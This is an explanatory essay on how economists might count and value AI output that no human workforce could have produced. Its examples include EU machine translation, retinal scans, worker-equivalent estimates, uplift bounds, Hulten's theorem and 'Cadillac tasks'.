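# Measuring AI output that no human workforce could have produced

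## What counts as work no workforce could have done

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft contracts, translate documents, write software and read medical scans. Some of this output replaces work that people did, and economists have an established way to measure that change, by comparing the machine's cost and speed with the worker's. Other output has no worker to compare with, because nobody produced it before AI did and nobody would have. Economists have not settled how to count and value this second kind of output, or how much it changes estimates of growth and job losses.

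A company might use the same AI system both to replace human work and to do work it would not have paid people to do. When the system drafts a simple contract, it replaces a lawyer's work. The company might also have it review the research literature before every meeting. *AI Dark Output*, an essay by SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI industry, gives the example of literature reviews whose price falls from $2,000 to $2, at which point people run one before every project. The reviews before meetings replace nobody's work, since no company would have paid $2,000 to prepare for an ordinary meeting.

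The contract counts as replacement output, meaning AI output that people were producing, or would have produced, in a chosen baseline year. The reviews count as AI-only output, which would not exist with only human labour and pre-AI tools at that year's prices, workforce and deadlines. SemiAnalysis draws nearly the same line within "dark output", its term for AI work that national accounts fail to record.

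### Too expensive, too large, or beyond human ability

Output can be AI-only when people could do the work but nobody would pay what their labor costs. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. One developer had a backlog of tedious web portal updates that would have taken about 80 hours of clicking through a browser. With AI, the developer wrote a script for the job in an hour. Writing the script without AI would have taken perhaps 30 hours, which was still too long to justify, and the developer was sure that nobody would ever have made the updates by hand.

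Any competent employee could have done this work, so whether it counts as AI-only output depends on wages, and identical files could count in one office but not in another. Suppose the updates were worth $1,000 to the team. The cheapest way for a person to produce them is the 30-hour script, which costs $1,800 at $60 an hour and $600 at $20 an hour. At $60, the script costs more than the updates are worth, so nobody would have written it and it is AI-only output. At $20, somebody would have written it, so AI replaces that person's work.

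Other work would need more people than any employer could assemble in time. The European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) list 2.5 million pages from the Commission's translation department and more than 890 million from eTranslation, its machine translation service. The department has 1,895 staff, 68% of them language experts, and according to the Commission it produces 64% of its pages in-house and buys the rest from contractors. That is about 1,240 in-house pages per expert per year. At this rate, eTranslation's worker-equivalent, the number of people needed to produce its output by hand, is roughly 700,000. The United States had 75,300 interpreter and translator jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* page.

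Speed matters as much as volume. According to the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), the machine service handled about 2 million pages a day in 2024, with peaks of up to 7 million. On its busiest days, it processed more than twice what the human department delivers in a year. Higher pay would draw more people into translation, but they would take years to train, so it would not help meet a deadline a few days away. Wages therefore somewhat affect what counts as too large for people, though much less than they do for the portal updates.

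Some work is beyond human ability, whatever the wage. Ophthalmologists can learn a good deal about disease from a photograph of the retina, but nothing usable about the patient's sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that specialists do no better than chance at identifying sex from these images, and that trained neural networks do much better. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* cites a score of 0.97 for a model trained on large datasets, which means that, given one man's image and one woman's, the model ranks the pair correctly 97% of the time. Researchers still cannot identify the features it relies on.

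The retinal example is clear-cut but has little direct use, since a clinic already knows its patients' sex; researchers want the result for what it may reveal about how disease differs between men and women. In more valuable cases, a single run of a tool can produce both replacement output and AI-only output. For example, the Mayo Clinic developed a model that finds signs of pancreatic cancer on routine scans up to three years before diagnosis, before a tumour is visible. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the model identified nearly three times as many early cancers as specialists did (The National, 2026). This ratio implies that specialists find some of these cancers, but few. If they would have caught ten, the model caught nearly thirty, and up to ten of its finds duplicated theirs.

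### The baseline year and the level of detail

Both definitions use a baseline year, and the choice of year changes the totals. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over about thirty years as ordinary software improved, and then to $0.50 with AI. Suppose a household that would pay at most $200 for a will now gets one from a chatbot. The will is AI-only output if the baseline is the start of that period, when the household would not have paid $400, but replacement output if the baseline is the last year before AI, when it would have bought one for $150.

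The baseline year also determines which tools count as pre-AI. eTranslation dates from 2017 and had reached 205 million pages by 2021. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses an average workday in 2021 as its example of work before AI. If an economist used 2021 and counted that year's machine translation as an existing tool, about 685 million pages would be left to classify. A baseline before 2017 would leave nearly all 890 million. Either year is valid, but a figure for AI-only output means little without its baseline year. An older baseline tends to inflate the figure, because wages, software and demand would have kept changing even without AI.

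A harder problem is deciding how specifically to describe a task, meaning a unit of work that can be assigned to a person or a machine. Translation is an old task, but translating every product listing on a large marketplace overnight is new. eBay has 2.4 billion listings, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Assuming, generously, that a translator needs five minutes for each, translating them all into one language would take 200 million hours. That would occupy every interpreter and translator in the United States for about 16 months and cost $5.7 billion at their median wage of $28.58 an hour. Finishing in one eight-hour night would take 25 million translators.

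A statistician who records only "translation" will put all this in an existing category. METR points out that a request to translate one paragraph is narrower than the official task of rewriting material into other languages, and that economics has no standard way to divide work into tasks. Jobs are even broader categories than tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) observes that a lawyer or an engineer may keep the same title while moving from producing a routine output to checking AI's version of it or developing a new service.

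A description that is too fine also fails, because at the finest level all work is new. No lawyer had ever drafted this contract for this client on this date. A workable level is the one at which somebody decides whether to pay. Somebody at a marketplace decides whether to translate the whole catalogue into Polish tonight, not whether to have "translation" in general, and one can ask what that person would have decided at human prices.

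Some research avoids the difficulty by fixing the list of tasks in advance. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which models when firms would automate the visual part of a task, assumes that no new tasks emerge, leaves out new products and ignores any gain from accuracy above the human level. These simplifications are reasonable for a study of labour savings, but they exclude the portal updates and the retinal scans.

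### Never, or only later

Work that people had not done by a given date may be work they would have done later. In a staff survey by the AI company Anthropic (2025), employees estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not otherwise have happened. The researchers asked whether this work was new in kind or would have been done eventually, at a slower rate. One of the Microsoft developers now takes hours to build features that had been put off because they would have taken weeks or months. The team might have built those features without AI in a less busy quarter.

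The value AI adds depends on whether people would eventually have done the work. If a tool is worth $100 a year and AI delivers it three years early, AI has added $300. If nobody would ever have built the tool, AI has added $100 for every year the tool is used. Because the definition of AI-only output includes a deadline, work brought forward counts as AI-only until the date when people would have finished it, and as replacement output from then on.

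It can be very hard to estimate when people would have produced a result without AI. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The problem dated from 1859 and was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), so the proof looked like a strong candidate for work beyond human ability. Hours later, a Stanford professor made public a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The draft took 12 years and was released before a planned year of editing and review (EconoTimes, 2026, *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof*).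 Mathematicians are still reading it. If it holds, AI brought the theorem forward by a year or so. If it fails, the gap could be an unknown number of decades.

Whether this case counts also depends partly on how specifically the output is described. Some proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have been coming anyway, but no team would have produced the one Alpöge released. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Williams reckons this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The length may not be worth anything, though, since Alpöge (2026) expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, perhaps immediately.

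### Quantity, value and the people replaced

Economists use several concepts to distinguish how large an output is from how valuable it is. A hypothetical bureau that sells literature reviews illustrates them. In the baseline year, it sells 10 reviews at $2,000 each, for $20,000. It spends $4,000 on database access and other supplies, which leaves $16,000 of value added, defined as a producer's sales minus the goods and services it used up. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all producers. The bureau pays $12,000 of the $16,000 in wages, so its labour share is 75%. A country's labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. Each review takes 40 hours, so the staff work 400 hours.

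Suppose a bureau sells 10 reviews at $2,000 each. After AI arrives, the price falls to $2 and the bureau sells 1,000. Quantity has risen a hundredfold, but sales have dropped from $20,000 to $2,000. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, called the deflator. If the deflator reflects the full price drop, the new sales are worth $2 million at baseline prices, a hundredfold rise. If it leaves out the drop, measured output falls by 90%.

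Productivity, or output per unit of input, also depends on whether output is measured in reviews or in value added. Say one employee now runs the whole operation in 10 hours, for $300 in wages, and the bureau spends $1,500 on AI and databases. Reviews per hour have risen 4,000-fold. Value added is only $500, or $50 an hour, up 25% from $40. Labour's share of value added has fallen to 60%.

None of these figures gives the worth of the reviews to the people who read them. For that one needs the demand curve, which shows how many units buyers would take at each price. The bureau's might look like this:

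| Price per review | Reviews bought | Extra reviews at this price | Worth of each extra review to its buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10 | – | $2,000 or more |
| $500 | 40 | 30 | $500 to $2,000 |
| $50 | 200 | 160 | $50 to $500 |
| $2 | 1,000 | 800 | $2 to $50 |

Consumer surplus is what buyers would have paid for a product minus what they did pay, so someone who would have paid $50 for a review and pays $2 gains $48. The last column adds up to between $24,600 and $180,000, which is what the 990 new reviews are worth to their buyers. At the old price they would come to $1.98 million. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) explain the gap in *Formal Uplift*, a technical note for METR: when people did almost none of some work at the old cost, that is evidence that the work was worth little relative to the cost.

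The bureau's 1,000 reviews would have taken people 40,000 hours, equivalent to 20 full-time workers. But AI replaced at most the 400 hours that staff used to spend on ten reviews. How much AI produced, what that output is worth, and whose work it replaced are therefore separate questions, and the answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

The Commission's translations are a real case in which the answers about quantity, worth and replacement differ widely. eTranslation produced 890 million pages. Their worth is uncertain, because the system produces raw text, which readers use to get the gist of a document or translators use as a first draft, and few of those pages would ever have justified a professional's fee. As for replacement, TermCoord's *Translation in the European Union* puts the human department's output in 2012, before eTranslation existed, at 1.76 million pages. By 2025 that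 output had grown by about 40%. It might have grown faster without eTranslation, and any work that translators lost should be estimated from that possible shortfall rather than from the 700,000 worker-equivalents.

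## Converting AI output into human hours

The figure of 700,000 translators comes from the most common measure of AI output, the time people would need to produce the same thing. If a machine produces Q items in a year and a person would need h hours for each, the worker-equivalent is Q × h divided by the hours in a working year, about 2,000. Multiplying Q × h by an hourly wage w gives a sum of money that people often treat as the output's value. Q is usually easy to count, but for AI-only output nobody did the work by hand or earned a wage for it, so someone has to estimate h and choose w.

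### Asking a model how long people would take

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic used Claude to estimate the hours. For each of 100,000 conversations from the Claude.ai chat service, they asked the model how many hours a competent professional with the necessary knowledge, context and tools would need for the tasks the assistant did. They also asked how many minutes the user had spent, including time to read and check the answers. They then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of what each occupation does, took the median estimate for each task and multiplied it by the occupation's average hourly wage.

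On average, the tasks would have taken a person 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. At the extreme, users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum work that Claude estimated would take a teacher 4.5 hours. The sample adds up to about 140,000 hours, or 70 people working for a year, and $5.5 million in wages. That total includes new work as well as savings, because Claude estimated how long a professional would need, not whether anybody would have hired one.

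Tamkin and McCrory checked the estimates for consistency by rewording the question on 1,800 conversations. The answers barely changed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but a model can be consistently wrong, so they also tested accuracy on 1,000 jobs from open-source software projects whose developers had recorded how long each job took. Claude saw only each job's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The developers' own forecasts, made with full knowledge of the code, reached 0.50. The gap was wider on a measure that also reflects how much the times differ, with Claude at 0.46 and the developers at 0.67. Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones.

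Claude can therefore sort jobs by length nearly as well as developers can, but a total of hours depends heavily on the long jobs, which Claude underestimates. The test also covers only work that somebody thought worth doing by hand, and AI-only output has no recorded human time to compare with. Claude sometimes estimates that a programming task would take years of human work or millions of dollars, and Tamkin and McCrory sensibly use medians to keep such estimates from dominating the averages. But jobs that would take people years are also likely candidates for AI-only output, and the median gives them almost no weight.

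The time saved is uncertain too, since Anthropic cannot see what users do after a conversation ends. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some found that AI slowed people down. Users' own estimates can also be wrong. *AI's most important number has never been measured* describes a 2025 METR experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

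### From tokens to digital workers

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, starts from computing capacity instead of finished tasks. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates OpenAI's daily output of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, in two ways. The company's hardware could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day with its GPT-5 model. The estimate from usage was about 20 trillion, assuming that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day of 4,000 tokens each and that other software using the model added a quarter to that. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

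The next step was to decide how many tokens make up one person's working day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Alternatively, the estimate can be based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses to do an hour of a person's work, which is 100,000 to 1 million on software tasks that METR uses. Other researchers skip tokens and divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which gives a far smaller result.

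| What stands for one worker | Amount per day | Workers implied |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed over eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's tokens on eight hours of software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| A brain's assumed computing power | 86 billion billion operations | about 100,000 |

Using the two token-based rates, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of this roughly 750-fold spread comes from combining two uncertain numbers: how many tokens OpenAI generates a day and how many tokens equal a day of human work. If OpenAI generates 10 trillion tokens a day and a worker's day equals 8 million, the estimate is 1.25 million workers. With 100 trillion tokens a day and 240,000 per worker, it is more than 400 million.

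Better data on OpenAI's servers would narrow the estimate of tokens generated, but the number of tokens in a working day has no single true value. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, but it can use a million tokens on debugging that would take a person an hour. The thinking-speed rate also perversely counts a model as twice as many workers if it uses twice as many tokens to reach the same answer, so making the model more concise reduces the estimated workforce.

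Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, since the figure applies only to tasks that AI can already perform. The figure also measures capacity, which has kept growing. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for the most capable models as 33 to 171 million running at once. The capacity to run agents more than quadrupled in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Any worker count based on capacity would have grown by the same factor, even if the extra agents had produced nothing useful.

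### A hundred billion workers made of machinery

In a forum post about AI and employment, Lydia Nottingham extends the idea to machines of every kind. She counts in worker-equivalents, each being the work an average worker in 1700 could do in a year. By her rough estimate, the world now has 4 billion human workers and about 100 billion non-human worker-equivalents, so people do about 4% of the world's work.

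A hundred billion worker-equivalents is more than ten times the number of people alive, so the figure cannot represent people whom machines put out of work. Nottingham estimates that between 1900 and 2020 total work grew about 16-fold and human labour about 2.5-fold. This history supports her point that the amount of work can grow, and that machines can do more of it without people doing less. The hundred-billion figure is much harder to defend as a measurement, because the unit suits only some machines. One can convert a tractor's ploughing into labourers of 1700, but not an X-ray machine's output, since no number of those labourers could have taken an X-ray.

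### Two centuries of arithmetic at a clerk's wage

Arithmetic is a better long-run test, because hand calculation was a real job with a known speed and wage. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles the speed and price of computing devices from the nineteenth century onwards and sets the speed of hand calculation to one. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds, or multiply them in 80 seconds, has one unit of computer power. By this measure, a million computations by hand took 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 prices, or about $1.65 an hour. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of computation relative to wages fell by a factor of 73 trillion.

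To check his index, Nordhaus had an ordinary Dell computer add pairs of five-digit numbers a trillion times. The computer took 315 seconds. A person working at seven seconds a sum, without sleep, would need about 220,000 years.

Nordhaus estimates that by 2005 the United States had, for every hour worked, computer power equal to about a trillion people calculating by hand, up from a thousandth of a person in 1900. He does not value this power at clerks' wages, but his figures imply that at $1.65 an hour, the computing available during one employee's 40-hour week would have been worth $66 trillion. That is more than the income of the entire world that year, which was under $50 trillion at market exchange rates.

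Computation has become much cheaper since then, though Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) found that the decline in cost had slowed since the mid-2010s. By January 2026, the world's AI hardware had the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 of these chips perform about 10 trillion trillion operations a day when running models. Scaled up to 15 million chips, and at Nordhaus's rough rate of 475 hand computations per machine operation, a day's AI computing would be worth about $70 trillion trillion at the clerk's wage. That is more than 500 billion years of world income, which is about $120 trillion a year.

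These conversions are crude. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* warns that the data in an earlier version of Nordhaus's study appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. But the conclusion can hold despite very large errors. If the conversion were a million times too high, a day's computing would still come to more than 500,000 years of world income.

Nordhaus warns against reading the growth in computer power as growth in welfare. As computation became cheaper, people used it for things that mattered less, and its marginal productivity, meaning what one more unit adds to output, probably fell about as fast as its cost. He instead judges its contribution to the economy by its share of the capital stock. Computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of American capital in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, a large increase but far smaller than the trillionfold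 growth in computer power.

### Why hours times wages goes wrong

The clerks' total is absurd because nobody would have bought that much arithmetic at $458 per million computations. The same error is easier to miss when the numbers are small. In Anthropic's sample, the average legal task would have cost $119 in a professional's time. Suppose a tenant asks Claude to explain a clause in a lease and would have paid a lawyer at most $10 for the answer. Measured by human cost, the answer is valued at $119, a price the tenant would have refused. For work that people could do but nobody would pay for, the human cost is an upper limit on what the output is worth to its buyer. METR has developed this point into formal bounds. The true value may be close to the limit or, as with the arithmetic, far below it.

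Using today's wage is a separate mistake, because hiring on such a scale would raise it. Adding 700,000 people to the 75,300 interpreter and translator jobs in the United States would make the workforce about ten times as large. If doubling translators' pay would quadruple their number, pay would have to rise from $28.58 an hour to about $92. At that wage, the European Commission's machine-translated pages would represent nearly $130 billion of labour, compared with $40 billion at the old wage. The scarcer the human workers, the higher the estimate, even though the pages are equally useful to their readers in both calculations.

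Some output has no h to estimate. More time or more colleagues would not help an ophthalmologist tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The alternative to AI can also be a physical process, such as the laboratory work scientists otherwise do to determine the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts. In its prompt, Anthropic asks the model for a number of hours and does not give it the option of answering that nobody could do the task. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and treats its worker count as, at most, a lower bound on AI's future economic impact, partly because AI will be able to do things that no human could.

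### Where human hours are useful

Human hours still work as a measure when AI replaces work that people were already paid to do. If a company was paying someone to write its invoices, and AI saves two hours of that work a week, the company saves roughly two hours' wages, provided it stops paying for the time or finds another use for it. The measure works here because the company was already willing to pay those wages, and the change is too small to affect them.

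Human work is also a fair standard for comparing AI systems, as long as people actually do the tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier, smaller trial by one of the group's researchers, AI had failed every task.

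Even when estimated hours are unreliable in absolute terms, they can also track changes over time if the method stays the same. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had given it at least one job that would take a person more than half an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. The measure is generous because one such job is enough for a user to count, but it shows that people had begun to hand over larger pieces of work.

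Worker-equivalents can also help to decide whether output is AI-only. For example, translating eBay's listings overnight would take 25 million translators. This test does not need a precise estimate of the hours. Even if the figure were a hundred times too high, the job would still need 250,000 translators, more than three times as many as work in the United States.

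## From hours saved to value gained

Someone who uses AI to do ten hours' worth of work in one hour may not be ten times as productive, because without AI they might have left that work undone and spent the hour on something more useful. In May 2026, Cunningham and Whitfill worked out how far the time saved can differ from the value gained. They modeled one person who divides a fixed number of working hours among tasks. When AI makes some tasks quicker, the person changes how much of each to do.

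Uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity, can mean three things in this model:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a typical day's work from before AI takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for a typical day's work once AI is available. "New tasks" means everything the person now does, including old tasks and tasks that make no use of AI.
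- Uplift in value is the worth of the day's work with AI divided by the worth of the day's work before it.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. METR supposes that the day's value is the square root of documents times pull requests.

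In the formulas below, b and a are the hours one unit of a task takes before and after AI, and x and y are the number of units the person does before and after. V is value, and Σ sums over all tasks.

| Measure | Formula | The engineer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Σ(b × x) ÷ Σ(a × x) | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours = 1.33 |
| Uplift in value | V(y) ÷ V(x) | 5.66 ÷ 4 = 1.41 |
| Uplift on new tasks | Σ(b × y) ÷ Σ(a × y) | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours = 1.50 |

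### Why value lies between the other two

With AI, the engineer could do the old day's work in six hours. In eight hours, they could do a third more of everything, which would be worth a third more. They chose a different mix, four documents and eight pull requests, so this mix must be worth at least as much. Value has therefore risen by at least the uplift on old tasks, which is a third.

The value of the engineer's day has risen by at most half, the uplift on new tasks. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so before AI the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in eight hours, worth two-thirds as much. The engineer chose to do four documents and four pull requests instead, so the old day's work must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's.

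Neither step uses the square-root formula, which only determines where value falls between the limits. The more AI changes the relative time tasks take, the further apart the limits are. In a more extreme example from METR, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after. The uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

The argument dates from 1924, when the Russian economist A. A. Konüs asked how much more a household would have to spend to stay equally well off after prices change. Pricing the household's old basket of goods overstates the rise in its cost of living, because the household can switch away from whatever has become expensive. Pricing its new basket understates the rise, because the household could have lived equally well on a cheaper mix before the change. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) gives short proofs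 of both limits. METR's version replaces prices with hours and the basket with a day's tasks. Konüs's paper appeared in English only in 1939, and *On the Problem of the Purchasing Power of Money* (Diewert and Zelenyuk, 2023) quotes an editor's note that others had meanwhile discovered many of its results independently.

When the two limits are close, Diewert recommends taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For the engineer this gives 1.41, exactly the uplift in value, and the mean is also exact in METR's extreme example. These matches are partly luck, because the square-root formula belongs to a family for which Diewert proves that the mean is exact. With other formulas, the mean would be an approximation.

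### When the limits fail

The proof relies on value rising in proportion to output, so that a third more of everything is worth a third more. Suppose AI doubles the speed of every task, and the engineer does twice as much of each. The uplift is then 2 on both old and new tasks. But if the extra documents and pull requests are worth less than the original ones, value might rise by only 50%, which is below both limits.

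Cunningham and Whitfill suggest avoiding this problem by measuring value in time. They ask how many hours the engineer would have needed without AI to match the value of the new day's work. Here the answer is 16 hours instead of eight, so the uplift is again 2, although the employer has gained only 50%. Without proportional scaling, the answer can also depend on whether one matches the old day's value or the new day's. The old-task limit then applies only in the first case, and the new-task limit only in the second. Diewert calls proportional scaling a fairly restrictive assumption for households, because it implies that a family with twice the income buys twice as much of everything, and the evidence contradicts that.

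The proof also assumes that people use their time well, which requires them to know how much AI helps with each task. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, so switches to six documents and four pull requests. That day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take ten without it, an uplift on new tasks of 25%. This is lower than the 33% uplift on old tasks, so the order reverses, and value rises by only 22%. METR acknowledges that such mistakes can reverse the order. It adds that people may spend time on a task now to learn, and that employers find it hard to reward staff for using their time productively.

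The developers who took 19% longer with AI tools thought the tools had made them faster. METR (2026), a second experiment of this kind, found that the choice of tasks had also become a problem. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The resulting list represents neither the work developers did before AI nor the work they do with it, so the time saved on it is not a reliable lower or upper limit on the value gained.

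### A thousandfold fall in price

The same reasoning works with money in place of hours. Suppose purchases of the literature reviews rise from 100 to 100,000 a year when the price falls from $2,000 to $2, so that spending stays at $200,000. Buyers save $1,998 on each of the original 100 reviews, or $199,800 in total. They gain at least this much, since they could have gone on buying 100. They gain at most $199.8 million, which is a saving of $1,998 on all 100,000 reviews, because nobody bought the other 99,900 at $2,000, so none of those was worth more than that.

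The upper limit is a thousand times the lower one. The true gain is the area under the demand curve between the two prices. It depends on how many reviews people would have bought at the prices in between. Suppose they would have spent a total of $200,000 whatever the price, buying 200 reviews at $1,000 each or 2,000 at $100. Economists call such demand unit-elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1%. The gain is then 200,000 × ln(1,000), or about $1.38 million. The formula has a logarithm because each halving of the price adds the same amount, about $139,000, and going from $2,000 to $2 takes almost ten halvings.

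Of this $1.38 million, $199,800 is the saving on the original 100 reviews, which are replacement output. The remaining $1.18 million comes from the 99,900 AI-only reviews. Each of these is worth about $14 on average to its buyer, who pays $2, but would be counted as $2,000 if valued at the cost of a human-written review.

Unit-elastic demand is only one of many possibilities. Each of the patterns below starts with 100 reviews at $2,000 and ends with 100,000 at $2:

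| What buyers would have done at prices in between | Gain |
|---|---|
| Bought no extra reviews until the price fell to $5, then all of them | $0.5 million |
| Spent $200,000 at any price | $1.38 million |
| Bought all the extra reviews as soon as the price fell to $1,500 | $150 million |

An economist who sees only the first and last prices cannot tell these apart. The geometric mean of the two limits, which was exact for the engineer, is $6.3 million here and matches none of them. A gradual fall in price would be much more informative, because it would show how many people buy at $1,000, $100 and $10.

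### Hulten's theorem

The unit-elastic calculation is closely related to a standard way of estimating how technology affects a whole economy. According to Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate productivity by the gain times that activity's share of spending. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) defines this share as a producer's sales divided by GDP. If an industry with sales of 4% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) rises by 0.04%.

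Under Hulten's theorem, when markets are efficient, the effect of a small productivity change in an industry on GDP depends only on the industry's sales as a share of GDP. This is hard to believe for large changes. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem gives them the same weight, yet losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage than losing much of Walmart.

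The theorem fails for large changes because spending shares shift as prices change. One can treat a large change as a series of small ones and apply the theorem to each, using the share at that point. The steps add up to the share times the logarithm of the total change if the share stays constant, as it did for the literature reviews, where spending stayed at $200,000. If the share changes, this formula is an approximation and can be a poor one. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for the change in oil's share raised the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

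The theorem gives no gain for AI-only output, however useful that output is. Nobody spent anything on such work before AI, so its starting share is zero, and the theorem multiplies by that share.

### Cadillac tasks and cheap gold

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it much faster, and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, instead of making all cars cheaper. Suppose the price of a Cadillac falls from $60,000 to the Toyota's $30,000. A driver who was going to buy the Toyota but thinks the Cadillac is worth $5,000 more gains $5,000 by switching. The $30,000 price cut greatly overstates the benefit, because this driver would never have bought the Cadillac at the old price.

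Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with the coding tool Claude Code once its underlying model, Opus 4.5, could produce a working app from a single request. An app that would once have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no personal software before, even when earlier AI tools made it somewhat faster, so they conclude that the gain in value was modest. The demand curve for such a task is L-shaped, with almost no demand until the time required is close to zero and a great deal after that. The new-task limit can then exceed the true gain by any factor.

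Cunningham also imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Judged by its earlier spending, a household that spent almost nothing on gold gains almost nothing. But once gold is cheap, the household buys many things made of it, and might end up spending 1% of its income on gold. At the old price, that gold would have cost as much as the household's entire income, so the household would have needed nearly twice its income to afford everything it now buys. By this second measure, the technology has nearly doubled the household's income, but that overstates the gain, because much of the gold just replaces steel or bronze.

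Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers say AI has made them two to ten times as productive while GDP growth stays modest. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value. Epoch AI estimates how long the code for OpenAI's Codex would have taken to write by hand, but likewise notes that some of it would have been too expensive to write at all.

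However, AI-only output is not always a Cadillac task. The cost of having people do the work is only an upper limit on its value, and that limit can be very high. Translating eBay's listings by hand would cost $5.7 billion. An overnight translation might be worth $50,000 or $500 million to the company, but nobody would have commissioned it from people at either value. People also leave valuable work undone because they cannot raise the money or do not know it is possible.

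### How readily people switch

The elasticity of substitution describes how readily buyers or producers switch between two things when their relative price changes. For a worker, the two things are the tasks that AI speeds up and all other tasks. At an elasticity of 0, the worker does both in fixed proportions. At 1, the share of time spent on each stays the same, and above 1 the worker spends more time on the tasks that AI speeds up. If s is the share of time spent on those tasks before AI, k the speedup and e the elasticity, output rises by a factor of ((1 − s) + s × k^(e − 1))^(1/(e − 1)).

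Cunningham applies this formula to a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of a person's time. The answer depends heavily on whether the 10% describes the person's time before they adopted AI or afterwards:

| Elasticity | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

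Suppose a person spends one hour of a ten-hour day on these tasks before AI. With an elasticity of 0, AI cuts that hour to 12 minutes and the day's work to 9.2 hours, so the person can do 8.7% more of everything. With an elasticity of 2, they shift time to the faster tasks until these take up 36% of the day, and the gain is 40%.

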